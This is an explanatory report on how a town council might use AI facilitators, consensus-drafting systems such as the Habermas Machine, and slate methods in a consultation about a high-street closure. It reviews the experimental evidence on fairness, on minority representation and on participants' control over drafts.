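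The phrase is a little strong for the evidence. Participation was already fairly even, so there was not much inequality to remove. Each person sent five messages on average, with a variance of 2.2, or a standard deviation of about 1.5 messages. Counting messages also misses some of what people may mean by inclusion. If the facilitator asks a participant by name for her opinion, she has been offered a chance to speak, even if she sends no more messages than before.

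However, people did not report feeling more heard in the facilitated rounds. Everyone rated how heard they felt after every round, while the praise came from participants explaining why they had preferred a facilitator. The comments therefore show what supporters liked, but they are poor evidence that facilitation made the group as a whole feel more included.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two earlier experiments that had a different result. They tested a bot that raised arguments nobody had mentioned. Groups of four or five people discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes, with 1,786 participants in the first experiment and 2,611 in the second. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the discussion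 with the list, and the bot introduced a missing argument with the words "Have you considered".

The bot broadened the discussion. In the first experiment, groups mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. In the second, the averages were 15.4 without the bot, 16.6 when it was labelled "AI Moderator" and 17.4 when it was labelled "Moderator", though the difference between the two labels was not statistically significant. The bot had no effect on how evenly people took part.

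But in the second experiment, participants with either moderator bot rated the discussion about 0.19 standard deviations lower on a combined measure of how well it represented their own and others' views and how freely they could speak. They also felt that everyone had less opportunity to contribute. In the first experiment, perceived representativeness fell by a smaller and less certain amount, and perceived opportunity to contribute did not fall, so Vuk and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

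Vuk and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people with minority views would feel represented when their arguments came up. One possible explanation is that an argument from a bot takes up part of the discussion without showing that anyone in the group shares the view. If a bot mentions deliveries before the shopkeeper does, the subject has been covered, but she has lost the chance to introduce it and explain why it matters to her.

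### When the group already leans one way

A facilitator that looks for common ground may be least neutral in a group whose members mostly agree. In *Consensus or Diversity*, Xia, Wang and colleagues studied this at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Four groups of four master's students discussed two Dutch climate policies. In one session, an AI system summarised the discussion and pointed out common ground. In the other, it used a national survey to find a type of person whose view was missing and raised that person's likely objections.

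Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned when the AI looked for common ground. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy at the start. Most groups became more moderate when the AI raised missing views. Participants also thought this version did more to stop a few people from dominating, but their ratings of how equally and respectfully the group treated differing opinions did not reliably differ between the two versions.

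Four groups are too few to establish any of this, and there was no session without AI for comparison. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Li and colleagues' much larger experiment on preparation offers some support for the underlying concern. In the 88 groups with no opposing views, opinions became more extreme during discussion, whether or not the members had prepared with a chatbot. This did not happen in groups with members on both sides.

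The council should mix supporters and opponents of the closure in each group before it relies on AI to supply the missing side. A real opponent can answer questions and change her mind, and she has to live with the result. If a group still lacks a view that is common in the town, the chair could read out what a resident said in an interview, with that resident's permission, instead of using AI to guess at the argument.

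### Automated and human moderation

The charity study had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether one would do better. Evidence on that question comes mainly from a video platform built at Stanford University, which works quite differently. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe it in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. The software runs a queue of speakers, keeps the group to its agenda and sends private prompts to people who have been quiet, all without a moderator character. Some prompts suggest an argument that the group has hardly discussed. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025.

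*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) contains the first comparison with human moderators. An online event in Japan that used the platform did about as well as an earlier, in-person event with human moderators on a very similar topic. There were also early signs that men and women took part more equally. But the two events differed in participants, timing and format, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the moderator.

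Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* reports better results from a later Finnish trial, a Citizens' Parliament of 671 people. The organisers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with human moderators, online with human moderators, or online with automated moderation. Groups of about ten discussed citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel prices. Participants learned, and their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised, in all three conditions. Herne and Grönlund conclude that the type of meeting made no overall difference to the outcomes.

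In Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Grönlund said that almost all participants thought the event was a success, and Herne said that automated moderation costs considerably less. Gelauff and colleagues report that a trial in Nepal using an audio-only version of the platform had mostly similar results.

These findings are encouraging about automated turn-taking, but they do not show that it preserves legitimacy. If the Finnish conditions were equal in size, each had about 224 people. Even if their answers were independent, a conventional test would miss a drop of 0.2 standard deviations, the margin suggested earlier, more than 40 per cent of the time. Participants were also not asked to reach a joint decision, so the researchers could not measure whether a losing side accepted the outcome.

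The findings also provide little evidence about facilitators like those in the charity study. Software that manages a queue cannot restate a proposal or announce that the group agrees. It can still influence the content through its prompts, but it has far fewer opportunities to steer than a language model that comments every minute. A council that mainly needs orderly turns and some encouragement for quiet residents can therefore get both without letting the AI comment on the discussion.

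A newer experiment could provide more direct evidence. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a trial in Finland in spring 2026 in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers varied whether AI helped the students learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their viewpoints. They measured trust and the perceived quality of the discussion and its outcome, but their conference abstract includes no results.

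### Rules for the facilitator

If the council uses a language model as a facilitator, it should first limit how much the model says. In the first charity experiment, the Gemini facilitator wrote about 82 per cent of the words in a discussion, and GPT-5 mini about 85 per cent. Participants still preferred both to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote much less, so their preferences are a poor guide to how much a facilitator should write. In the second experiment, the most common complaint about the summarising facilitator was that it interrupted too often.

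An AI facilitator would take more time from participants in a spoken meeting, because they can't talk while it is talking. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, the summarising facilitator's 186 words would take up about a quarter of a five-minute discussion. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on large online deliberations, warns that excessive moderation can make a process seem less fair and legitimate, because people may censor themselves or under-represented groups may be excluded.

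The council could limit the facilitator to two minutes of speaking in a forty-minute discussion. The facilitator could open the session, speak when the group asks it to, and summarise once before the end. It could send reminders to quiet residents privately, as on the Stanford platform, without using the group's time or singling anyone out. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, but a fixed limit lets anyone check whether the facilitator kept to it.

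The second rule should be that the facilitator never suggests a figure, calculates an average or asks the group to confirm one person's proposal. If the group needs to compare figures, everyone should first write theirs down privately, and the screen should then show them all at once without names. An unusual proposal would still be visible, but as one among several. The rule should also cover proposals without numbers, such as "a trial closure on Saturdays", because a facilitator can give these undue weight too.

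The council can check for breaches by reading the transcripts, but it probably can't measure steering from its own results. The second charity experiment needed an average of 75 groups per charity for each type of facilitation to detect a shift of 5.5 points. Twelve groups would be too few to detect a shift of that size. As with the test of legitimacy, several councils would have to pool their data, and they should compare what the groups decided as well as how far they agreed.

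Finally, the council should compare how heard people felt with what happened in the discussion. Speaking time is easy to measure from a recording, but equal time is of little value to someone whom everyone ignores. The council also needs to measure uptake, meaning how often others respond to a point or build on it. An invented example shows why:

| Resident | View on closure | Share of speaking time | Points raised | Points others took up | Feeling heard (out of 5) |
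|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Against | 26% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Retired driver | Against | 14% | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Cyclist | For | 24% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Parent | For | 20% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Student | For | 16% | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two opponents made up 40 per cent of the group and had 40 per cent of the speaking time, and both said they felt heard. But the others took up only one of their six points, compared with six of the nine points that supporters raised. Measuring speaking time or asking participants whether they felt heard would not have revealed this difference.

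This pattern in one group would prove little, since some points deserve no reply, but finding it across twelve groups would be a serious warning. Two people who don't know which side each speaker favours should count the points independently and compare their results. A language model could do most of the counting, but people would need to check a sample, because the model that scored discussions for Li and colleagues matched human raters well on some qualities and hardly at all on others. The council should do the count after the first session, so that if nobody has responded to the shopkeeper's problem with deliveries, the chair can put it first on the agenda for the second.

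## Drafting the group statement

After the twelve groups finish talking, someone has to write down what their members can jointly endorse. The text matters a great deal to the shopkeeper because councillors will read it, and few will read the transcripts. A human chair would usually show the group a draft, listen to complaints and revise it. The Habermas Machine automates much of this work and tests many drafts before anyone sees one.

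### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler and colleagues modelled the system on a "caucus mediator", who meets each side privately and then proposes something that everyone might accept. Members of a group never speak to one another. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion. Groups in the experiments usually had five members, and the average opinion was 65 words long.
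2. A language model turns the opinions into 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a shortlist.
5. The members rank the shortlisted statements themselves, and the same counting rule picks the winner.
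6. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts again with their comments.

The counting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other wins. If none does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule gives more weight to the stronger victories. Near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which is important when one model has written all 16.

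The researchers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues attribute the statements' popularity mostly to the simulated election. They also report that their small, dated ranking model did better than a large general-purpose model not trained for the task. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so the result may not hold today. Still, a council that pastes its interview notes into a chatbot and asks for a consensus statement is using a different method, because no step simulates the residents' votes.

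### An election with one misread ballot

Suppose a group of five is choosing among three drafts. Draft A keeps the high street open to cars, draft B closes it except to delivery vans in the morning, and draft C closes it to all vehicles. Two members, including the shopkeeper, rank the drafts A, B, C. Two others rank them C, B, A. The fifth, a café owner, ranks them B, A, C.

Only the café owner puts B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so B wins. Now suppose the café owner wrote mostly about how hard it is to get supplies without a vehicle, and the model predicts that she would rank the drafts A, B, C.

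| Contest | True rankings | Café owner misread |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 3–2 | B wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |

Draft A now beats both of the others. The model predicted four members' rankings correctly and swapped only the fifth member's first two choices, but the group still gets a draft that three of its five members like less than the compromise.

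*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the language model GPT-4o could predict people's ratings of statements about abortion policy. The model had each person's written answers and their ratings of four other statements. When a person had rated two statements differently, the model put them in the right order about 87 per cent of the time.

Suppose the model in the high street example predicts each member's preference between A and B with 86 per cent accuracy, and its errors are independent. B wins the predicted count if at least three of the five predicted ballots rank it above A, which happens only 72 per cent of the time. The table shows how this figure changes if the average accuracy stays the same but the model predicts one side better than the other.

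| Accuracy for the three who prefer B | Accuracy for the two who prefer A | Average accuracy | Chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 72% |
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 82% |
| 80% | 95% | 86% | 55% |

The side that the model predicts less accurately loses support in the count, even though the rule weights every ballot equally. A supplier could truthfully advertise 86 per cent accuracy in all three cases. To judge whether the system is neutral, the council needs to know its accuracy for different kinds of resident.

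The result also depends on the counting rule. Some ranked elections eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes. That rule would eliminate B first and elect A, even if the model predicted every ranking correctly. Another rule picks the draft that is best for the least satisfied member. It would choose B with or without the error, because B is nobody's last choice. But it gives a lot of power to anyone who exaggerates their objections. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies this and other ideas of fairness to the writing itself, by treating the choice of each word or part of a word as a collective decision. No rule is neutral in every sense, so the council should choose one before it sees any drafts and be ready to defend it.

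The real ranking in step 5 corrects some errors, but members can rank only the drafts on the shortlist. If the simulated election eliminates B, they may never learn that it existed. The council could reduce this risk by adding the runner-up from the simulated election to the shortlist, along with a draft written by a person.

Ranking by the residents themselves should not be skipped to save time. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared human groups working on a logic puzzle with groups of AI stand-ins based on the same people. All members agreed in 24 per cent of the human groups, or 52 per cent if people who never submitted an answer are left out. For groups of stand-ins built on two DeepSeek models, the figures were 86 and 96 per cent. Unlike a road closure, a puzzle has a right answer, so these figures may not carry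 over, but they are a reason not to treat simulated agreement as a forecast of what residents will accept.

### Residents whose writing the model misreads

Tessler and colleagues' 2026 review compares a model that misinterprets some members to a ballot that some voters find confusing. It warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people most comfortable in non-standard English or another language.

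Recent evidence suggests that the problem persists in better models. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. Every family of models did worse on the second version. Yang also used a model that measures similarity of meaning to check that the paired texts meant nearly the same thing, so a loss of meaning is unlikely to explain the gap.

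The Habermas Machine's ranking model is a type of reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to score texts. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples of reward models that reversed their ranking of two texts when the wording changed to African American Language. It also presents partial evidence that such writing is rare in these models' training data. Yang found a less consistent penalty for dialect, which depended on the task and the model.

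Both studies concern American English, and neither tested a model that predicts how a particular person would rank group statements. They make it plausible that such a model would be less accurate for some people than for others, but they don't show how large the difference would be in a town meeting. Age could be another source of unequal accuracy, besides dialect. People over 65 were under-represented among the British participants whose data trained the Habermas Machine, although they may well be over-represented among residents who need to reach the high street by car.

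Fish and colleagues tried to limit the influence of writing style by having a language model condense each person's answers into bullet points. Statements were then drafted from these bullet points in a separate step. This may help a resident who writes awkwardly, but it adds a stage at which the system can distort her meaning.

Residents already rank the shortlist, so the council can check for unequal accuracy with little extra work by keeping the predicted rankings and comparing them with the real ones. If each resident ranks four drafts, there are six pairs to check per person. Ten residents who write in a second language would give 60 pairs, enough to reveal a large gap in accuracy but not a small one.

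### The comparison with human mediators

The best-known result about the Habermas Machine comes from a comparison with non-professional human mediators involving 439 people in 75 groups. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. They also rated the machine's statements higher for quality and endorsed them more strongly.

The AI's lead over the human mediators is modest, and they were weak competition, so a professional might do better. But they needed several minutes to write a statement, while the AI needed seconds. Even if its statements were only as good as theirs, it would be useful to a council with twelve groups and one experienced chair.

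Length explains part of the lead. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, even though the researchers had encouraged the mediators to write more. Length affected participants' rankings and ratings, but Tessler and colleagues report that the machine's statements still received stronger endorsement after they statistically adjusted for it. A better test would give both writers the same word limit.

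Neither side revised its drafts, so the experiment cannot show whether a person or a machine makes better use of criticism. Responding to criticism may be where an experienced mediator helps most. For example, if the shopkeeper objects to a sentence, a chair can ask her what would fix it.

The result most relevant to legitimacy comes from 155 outside raters, who judged the statements on nine qualities. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether a statement fairly summarized the group's opinions or included the minority's view.

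The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher, and its abstract reports that participants found the machine's statements more "unbiased". The closest support in the main results is the finding about the writer's own opinion, but a statement can be free of its writer's views and still treat one side of the group badly. That finding is also fairly uncertain, because its p-value of 0.028 rises to about 0.25 when multiplied by nine, the number of qualities tested. Only the machine's advantage in clarity and information remains significant after that correction.

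A council could reasonably tell residents that people tend to like the machine's drafts slightly more than an amateur's, but not that research has found the machine's drafts fairer.

### What an endorsement is worth

In surveys after the sessions, participants said most of the time that they had influenced the final outcome, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also often said they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process. These answers are encouraging about voice, since people who never spoke to one another still felt that their words had counted. But the outcome was a paragraph, not a practical decision such as a road closure, and "most of the time" may leave out many rounds in which someone in the minority felt they had no influence. Breaking the answers down by whether participants disagreed with the final text would give better evidence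 about losers' consent.

An endorsement can also mean little. Tessler and colleagues warn in a 2026 review that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance. All sixty residents could endorse "The high street should be safe, lively and accessible to everyone". If the council then closes the street and cites their unanimous support, the shopkeeper will feel that it used her endorsement against her. She might have accepted the closure more readily if nobody had asked her to endorse a statement.

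The review's definition of common ground, which is the system's goal, would avoid this. Common ground is what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement can therefore record a disagreement, for example that the group wants fewer cars at lunchtime but disagrees about deliveries. Such a statement is more useful to the council than a slogan, and the shopkeeper can endorse it without giving up her case.

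The council should ask each resident two separate questions about any draft, whether it describes the group's views accurately and whether they would accept the council acting on it. It could also add a line to each draft stating which options the text rules out. If a draft rules out nothing, endorsements of it are very weak evidence that residents would accept any particular decision.

Some critics object to the goal itself. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who deal only with a machine are not deliberating, because deliberation is a social process in which friction teaches people what others value. Sætra adds that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or empathise with one another. The machine may therefore have found wording that hides the conflict, which Sætra calls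 an "illusion of consensus". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related objection by Volpe, who notes that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, did not argue that deliberation should aim at consensus.

The point about measurement is correct but incomplete, because participants did report learning about other viewpoints. It is less clear how much the point matters for losers' consent. On the group-value model, the shopkeeper infers her standing from how others treat her, so she loses one source of that information if no neighbour ever answers her. But most of the evidence for the model concerns treatment by authorities, and nobody has shown that respect among participants makes losers more willing to accept a public decision. The council can avoid most of the problem by letting residents meet first and using the machine only to draft the statement.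 It can then ask residents whether they think the other side listened to them, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

### One statement or several

A deeply divided group may have no single statement worth endorsing. Fish and colleagues propose a slate instead, a short set of statements that may contradict one another, each representing a different part of the group. They call their approach generative social choice because it applies the mathematics of voting to statements that a language model generates rather than to a fixed list of candidates.

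Suppose a slate of five statements is to represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20 of them. The procedure searches for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, by trying to make the 20th-highest rating as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

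The procedure is designed to produce slates that satisfy balanced justified representation. A slate fails this standard if there are 20 or more people who would all rate some missing statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below that level. Fish and colleagues prove that the procedure meets the standard if the language model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. Real models do neither, so the proof shows that the design is sound but doesn't guarantee that any particular slate is fair.

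The researchers tested the method on abortion policy in August 2024. The system produced five statements after 100 US residents described their views at length. Three statements favoured legal abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed discomfort with it but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. They then asked a new sample of 100 people how well each statement captured their own view, and matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating.

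| Result among 100 new participants | Generative social choice | Slate from a single GPT-4o request |
|---|---|---|
| Matched statement captures their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Matched statement captures their view less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint (20 would break the rule) | 5 | 9 |

The elaborate method scored slightly higher than the simple request on every row. Matching people to statements after seeing their ratings also inflates both slates' scores. Before any matching, the average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, between "moderately" and "well". On a divisive question, most people find that a statement representing another camp captures their own views poorly, but nearly everyone can find one statement in a set of five that fits.

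A slate of equally long statements can mislead readers about how many people hold each opinion. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly split. Their version of the method sets a total word limit and gives each camp space in proportion to its size, so the nine would get 90 per cent of the words.

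Suppose 33 residents want a full closure of the high street, 18 want a closure with morning deliveries and 9 want to keep the cars. A 300-word slate divided proportionally would give them 165, 90 and 45 words. That fairly represents what residents want but records their reasons poorly, because an argument doesn't become weaker when fewer people make it. If one supplier's timetable makes the closure unworkable for a row of shops, the 45 words nine people share may not be enough to explain why. The council could divide space proportionally among the positions and attach a separate list of reasons with no such limit.

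A single statement and a slate also affect the losing side differently. With a single statement, the shopkeeper is asked to join the majority in endorsing a text she may only half believe. A slate includes her position in a document the council must read, without implying that she agreed to anything, which should make it easier for her to believe she had a voice. But a slate leaves the decision open, so the council has to explain why it followed one statement and not another. No experiment has yet compared how the two affect losers' acceptance of the outcome. A single statement is more useful when the group is close to agreement, but the council should ask for a slate if the drafts keep getting vaguer as the system looks for wider support.

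For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard called "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants had written, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a large enough group that the slate did not represent.

### Opinions that summaries leave out

Any system that drafts a statement for sixty people has to compress what they said, and it may compress some people's views more than others'. The largest recent test is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which compared summaries by 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States.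 They then used a model trained on people's ratings of summaries to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary covered each opinion.

All 18 models covered self-described minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in their overall scores, so switching to a better model would probably not solve the problem.

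The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one person's argument that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. Summaries covered these less well too, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap nearly vanished. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped, because people who felt outnumbered often had common opinions, and people with rare arguments often didn't know they were rare. The shopkeeper could lose out either as one of the few who want to keep the cars or as the only person whose supplier comes at ten.

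These gaps are less certain than they look, because a scoring model rather than participants rated the summaries in this part of the study. The model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, which was much higher than for general-purpose language models but far from perfect. Many self-described minority opinions were also hesitant, and vague opinions may simply have been harder for the model to match with a summary. A gap is not always unfair, since a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will cover rare views more briefly. The study does show that an organiser cannot assume a summary will cover all views evenly.

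Splitting the work into stages could make the problem worse. The Habermas Machine's experiments used groups of up to five. To reach larger numbers, Tessler and colleagues' 2026 review suggests drafting a statement for each small group, then combining those statements, and so on. It argues that people could check the text at every level. But suppose fifteen of the sixty residents want an exception for deliveries and are spread evenly over the twelve groups, with one in each of nine groups and two in each of the other three. They would be a minority in every group. If each group's statement followed its majority, the second stage would start from twelve statements that didn't mention deliveries, although a quarter of the residents had asked for the exception. The Habermas Machine's statements did give some weight to minority opinions, so each stage might lose only part of the minority's view,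 but the losses could add up over several stages.

The council can guard against this by checking the draft against the original interviews. Before anyone sees a draft, an official should list every distinct objection and request in the interviews, however few people raised it. A second person can then mark each item as present in the draft, missing or distorted. For sixty 20-minute interviews, this would take a few days. The ten o'clock delivery would be on the list even if only the shopkeeper had mentioned it, and the council would have to include it in the statement or explain why it didn't.

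## Letting participants correct, vote on and reject the draft

An official who checks the draft against the interviews can find that the ten o'clock delivery is missing, but the official then decides what to do about it. The shopkeeper may want to make that decision herself. A better first draft would leave fewer residents with something to correct, but it would not help those it still misrepresented, who have the most reason to reject the result. Being able to change the text may matter more to them than the quality of the first draft.

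Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to choose eight times between two AI hiring systems. The systems differed in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, who made the decision and what an applicant could do about it. A right to have a human review a rejection raised the chance that people chose a system by 15.6 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent, a large gain in accuracy, raised it by 28.5 points.

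But people valued the right to appeal about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. If they had wanted it only to correct errors, they should have valued it more when the system made more mistakes. A more accurate system is therefore no substitute for a right to object. However, the participants were only choosing between descriptions, and even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten.

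### Six forms of control

The table lists six powers that the council could give residents over a draft, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | What a resident can do | Who can still overrule her |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Say what is wrong with the draft | Whoever revises it |
| Correct the reading | Change the system's summary of her view, or its prediction of how she would rank the drafts | Nobody, but the draft may stay the same |
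| Rank | Help choose among the drafts on offer | Other residents, and whoever chose the shortlist |
| Amend | Put new wording to a vote | Other residents |
| Dissent | Publish an objection alongside the statement | Nobody, but the statement stands |
| Reject | Vote to stop the statement from going to the council | Other residents, if too few agree with her |

Commenting and correcting give participants process control, while ranking, amending and rejecting give them decision control, but only over the statement. The council still decides whether to close the street, so a resident who is content with the statement may resent the closure as much as one who isn't. A dissent doesn't change the group's decision, but it still gives the dissenter some power because the majority can't vote it down.

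The Habermas Machine let people comment on and rank its drafts. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues suggest also showing participants the system's predictions of their preferences and letting them correct any errors. The café owner whose ballot the system misread could have saved the compromise draft this way.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, up to three times per round so that nobody floods the process. People from under-represented camps would get more challenges, for example 3 + 2 × (1 − p), where p is their camp's share of the group. If nine of the sixty residents want to keep the cars, p is 0.15 and each of the nine gets 4.7 challenges, rounded to five. The paper also requires participants to ratify the final text and gives them a veto. The council would have to decide who holds the veto,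 since giving it to each resident would let one person block the other 59. The council could instead announce in advance that a statement goes forward only if more than half of the residents accept it.

Giving participants more control also takes more of their time. Low and colleagues point out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back. One round of corrections that everyone completes is probably better than four rounds that only the most determined residents finish.

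### Explaining a result and letting people change it

In 2019, before modern language models, Lee and colleagues tested explaining an algorithm's decision to a group and letting the group change it. They had 71 people in 23 groups divide snacks that they could keep. Spliddit, the website Lee and Baykal had studied earlier, made the first division from the points each person gave each item. Participants then saw how the algorithm worked, along with a table of everyone's points and what everyone received. Finally, they could try other divisions on their own, discuss them and change the result together. They rated the fairness of the division after each stage.

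| Average fairness out of 7 | Algorithm's division | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share: 44 people who first rated it 6 or 7 | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share: the other 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Group's result: 28 people who first rated it 6 or 7 | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result: the other 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

Splitting people by their first rating can mislead, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, so it helps to combine the rows. The average rating for people's own shares went from 5.38 to 5.19 after the explanation, then to 6.00 after the chance to make changes. For the group's result, it went from 4.79 to 5.04 and then to 5.92. On average, the explanation made little difference, while the chance to make changes added between 0.8 and 0.9 points.

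The explanation had a small average effect because it improved some participants' opinions of the outcome and worsened others'. Opinions improved among people who had guessed wrongly about what others wanted. One participant felt sorry for someone who had received two unappealing items, until the table showed that he had asked for them. Opinions worsened when the explanation showed that some people had received items worth far fewer points than others had, or that someone had gained by putting all their points on one or two items. Some participants also found that they disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness.

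The table of points also led twelve participants to blame a bad result on whoever had entered the points. One said that "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". A council could have the same effect if it showed the shopkeeper her interview summary beside the draft. She might blame herself for explaining the delivery badly when the system had misread a clear answer.

Seeing numerical scores made some people reluctant to use the control they had. In one group, two members agreed that one would give the other an item. They dropped the idea after a third member pointed out how much it would lower the giver's score, even though the giver had been happy with it. Residents should therefore see the system's prediction of their own ranking, so that they can correct it, but they should not see the predicted support for each draft before they vote.

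Only five of the 23 groups changed the division. Some people had tried the alternatives and found nothing better, while others valued hearing the reasons behind the points, such as wanting a particular snack for a flight. Groups got the discussion and the power to change the result together, so the experiment can't show which raised the ratings. It also had no comparison group, and the stakes were a few dollars' worth of food.

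### How little control people settle for

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested the effect of control without group discussion. Participants predicted students' maths test results and earned more for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

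A second study, with 816 people, varied how far participants could adjust the model's predictions. Forty-seven per cent chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71 per cent when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5 and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. People apparently wanted some control but cared little about how much.

The result has held up in a newer test. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted demand for rental bikes. Of those who could make limited adjustments to a model, 73.9 per cent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 per cent of those who could not. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect on their choice.

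This seems to conflict with the bonus experiment by Newman and colleagues, in which small adjustments did little to improve perceived fairness. But in that experiment the company's staff could make the adjustments, whereas in the forecasting studies people could make them themselves. Residents may likewise care more about whether they can change the draft than about whether an official can.

Evidence on contesting decisions partly supports this. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) examined explanations, human oversight and the ability to contest a decision. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the ability to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that having a human make the final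 decision raised people's willingness to choose a system more than any right of appeal did. These findings may differ because people value human decision-making more than human oversight.

The forecasting results also show how an organiser could abuse the offer of control. Participants earned money when a small concession persuaded them to use the model, because it usually predicted better than they did. A group statement has no correct answer, so participants don't gain in the same way by deferring to the machine. A council that let residents choose between "vibrant" and "lively" but not change the delivery times might win some acceptance without conceding anything.

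### What the critique round changed

The Habermas Machine let participants influence the whole statement by redrafting it after they criticised it. In three sets of experiments with 1,692 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

People might have preferred the revised statement only because it came later, or because they had put effort into it. To rule this out, the researchers recruited another 245 people, who wrote criticisms and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, one given the criticisms and one not. They ranked the statements from the version given their criticisms higher, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for statement length.

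The criticisms therefore improved the text. The experiment could not show how much people valued being able to criticise the draft, because everyone could. To test this, researchers could show the same final statement to people who had been able to criticise the draft and people who had not, then ask those on the losing side whether they would accept it.

Revision also moved the statements towards the minority's position. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to rate how far each opinion and each statement agreed or disagreed with the proposal. They then estimated where the statements fell between the majority's position (0) and the minority's (1). The first statements scored 0.29, matching the minority's average share of 29 per cent of members, and the revised statements scored 0.36. This is probably because the first statement suited the majority, so most of the objections came from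 the minority.

The minority made up 29 per cent of the members but had a weight of 0.36, so each person in it counted about 1.4 times as much as each person in the majority ((0.36 ÷ 0.29) ÷ (0.64 ÷ 0.71)). The weight is an estimate, with a plausible range of roughly 0.30 to 0.42. It measures only which side a text leans towards, so a statement could score well and still leave out the shopkeeper's reason for objecting.

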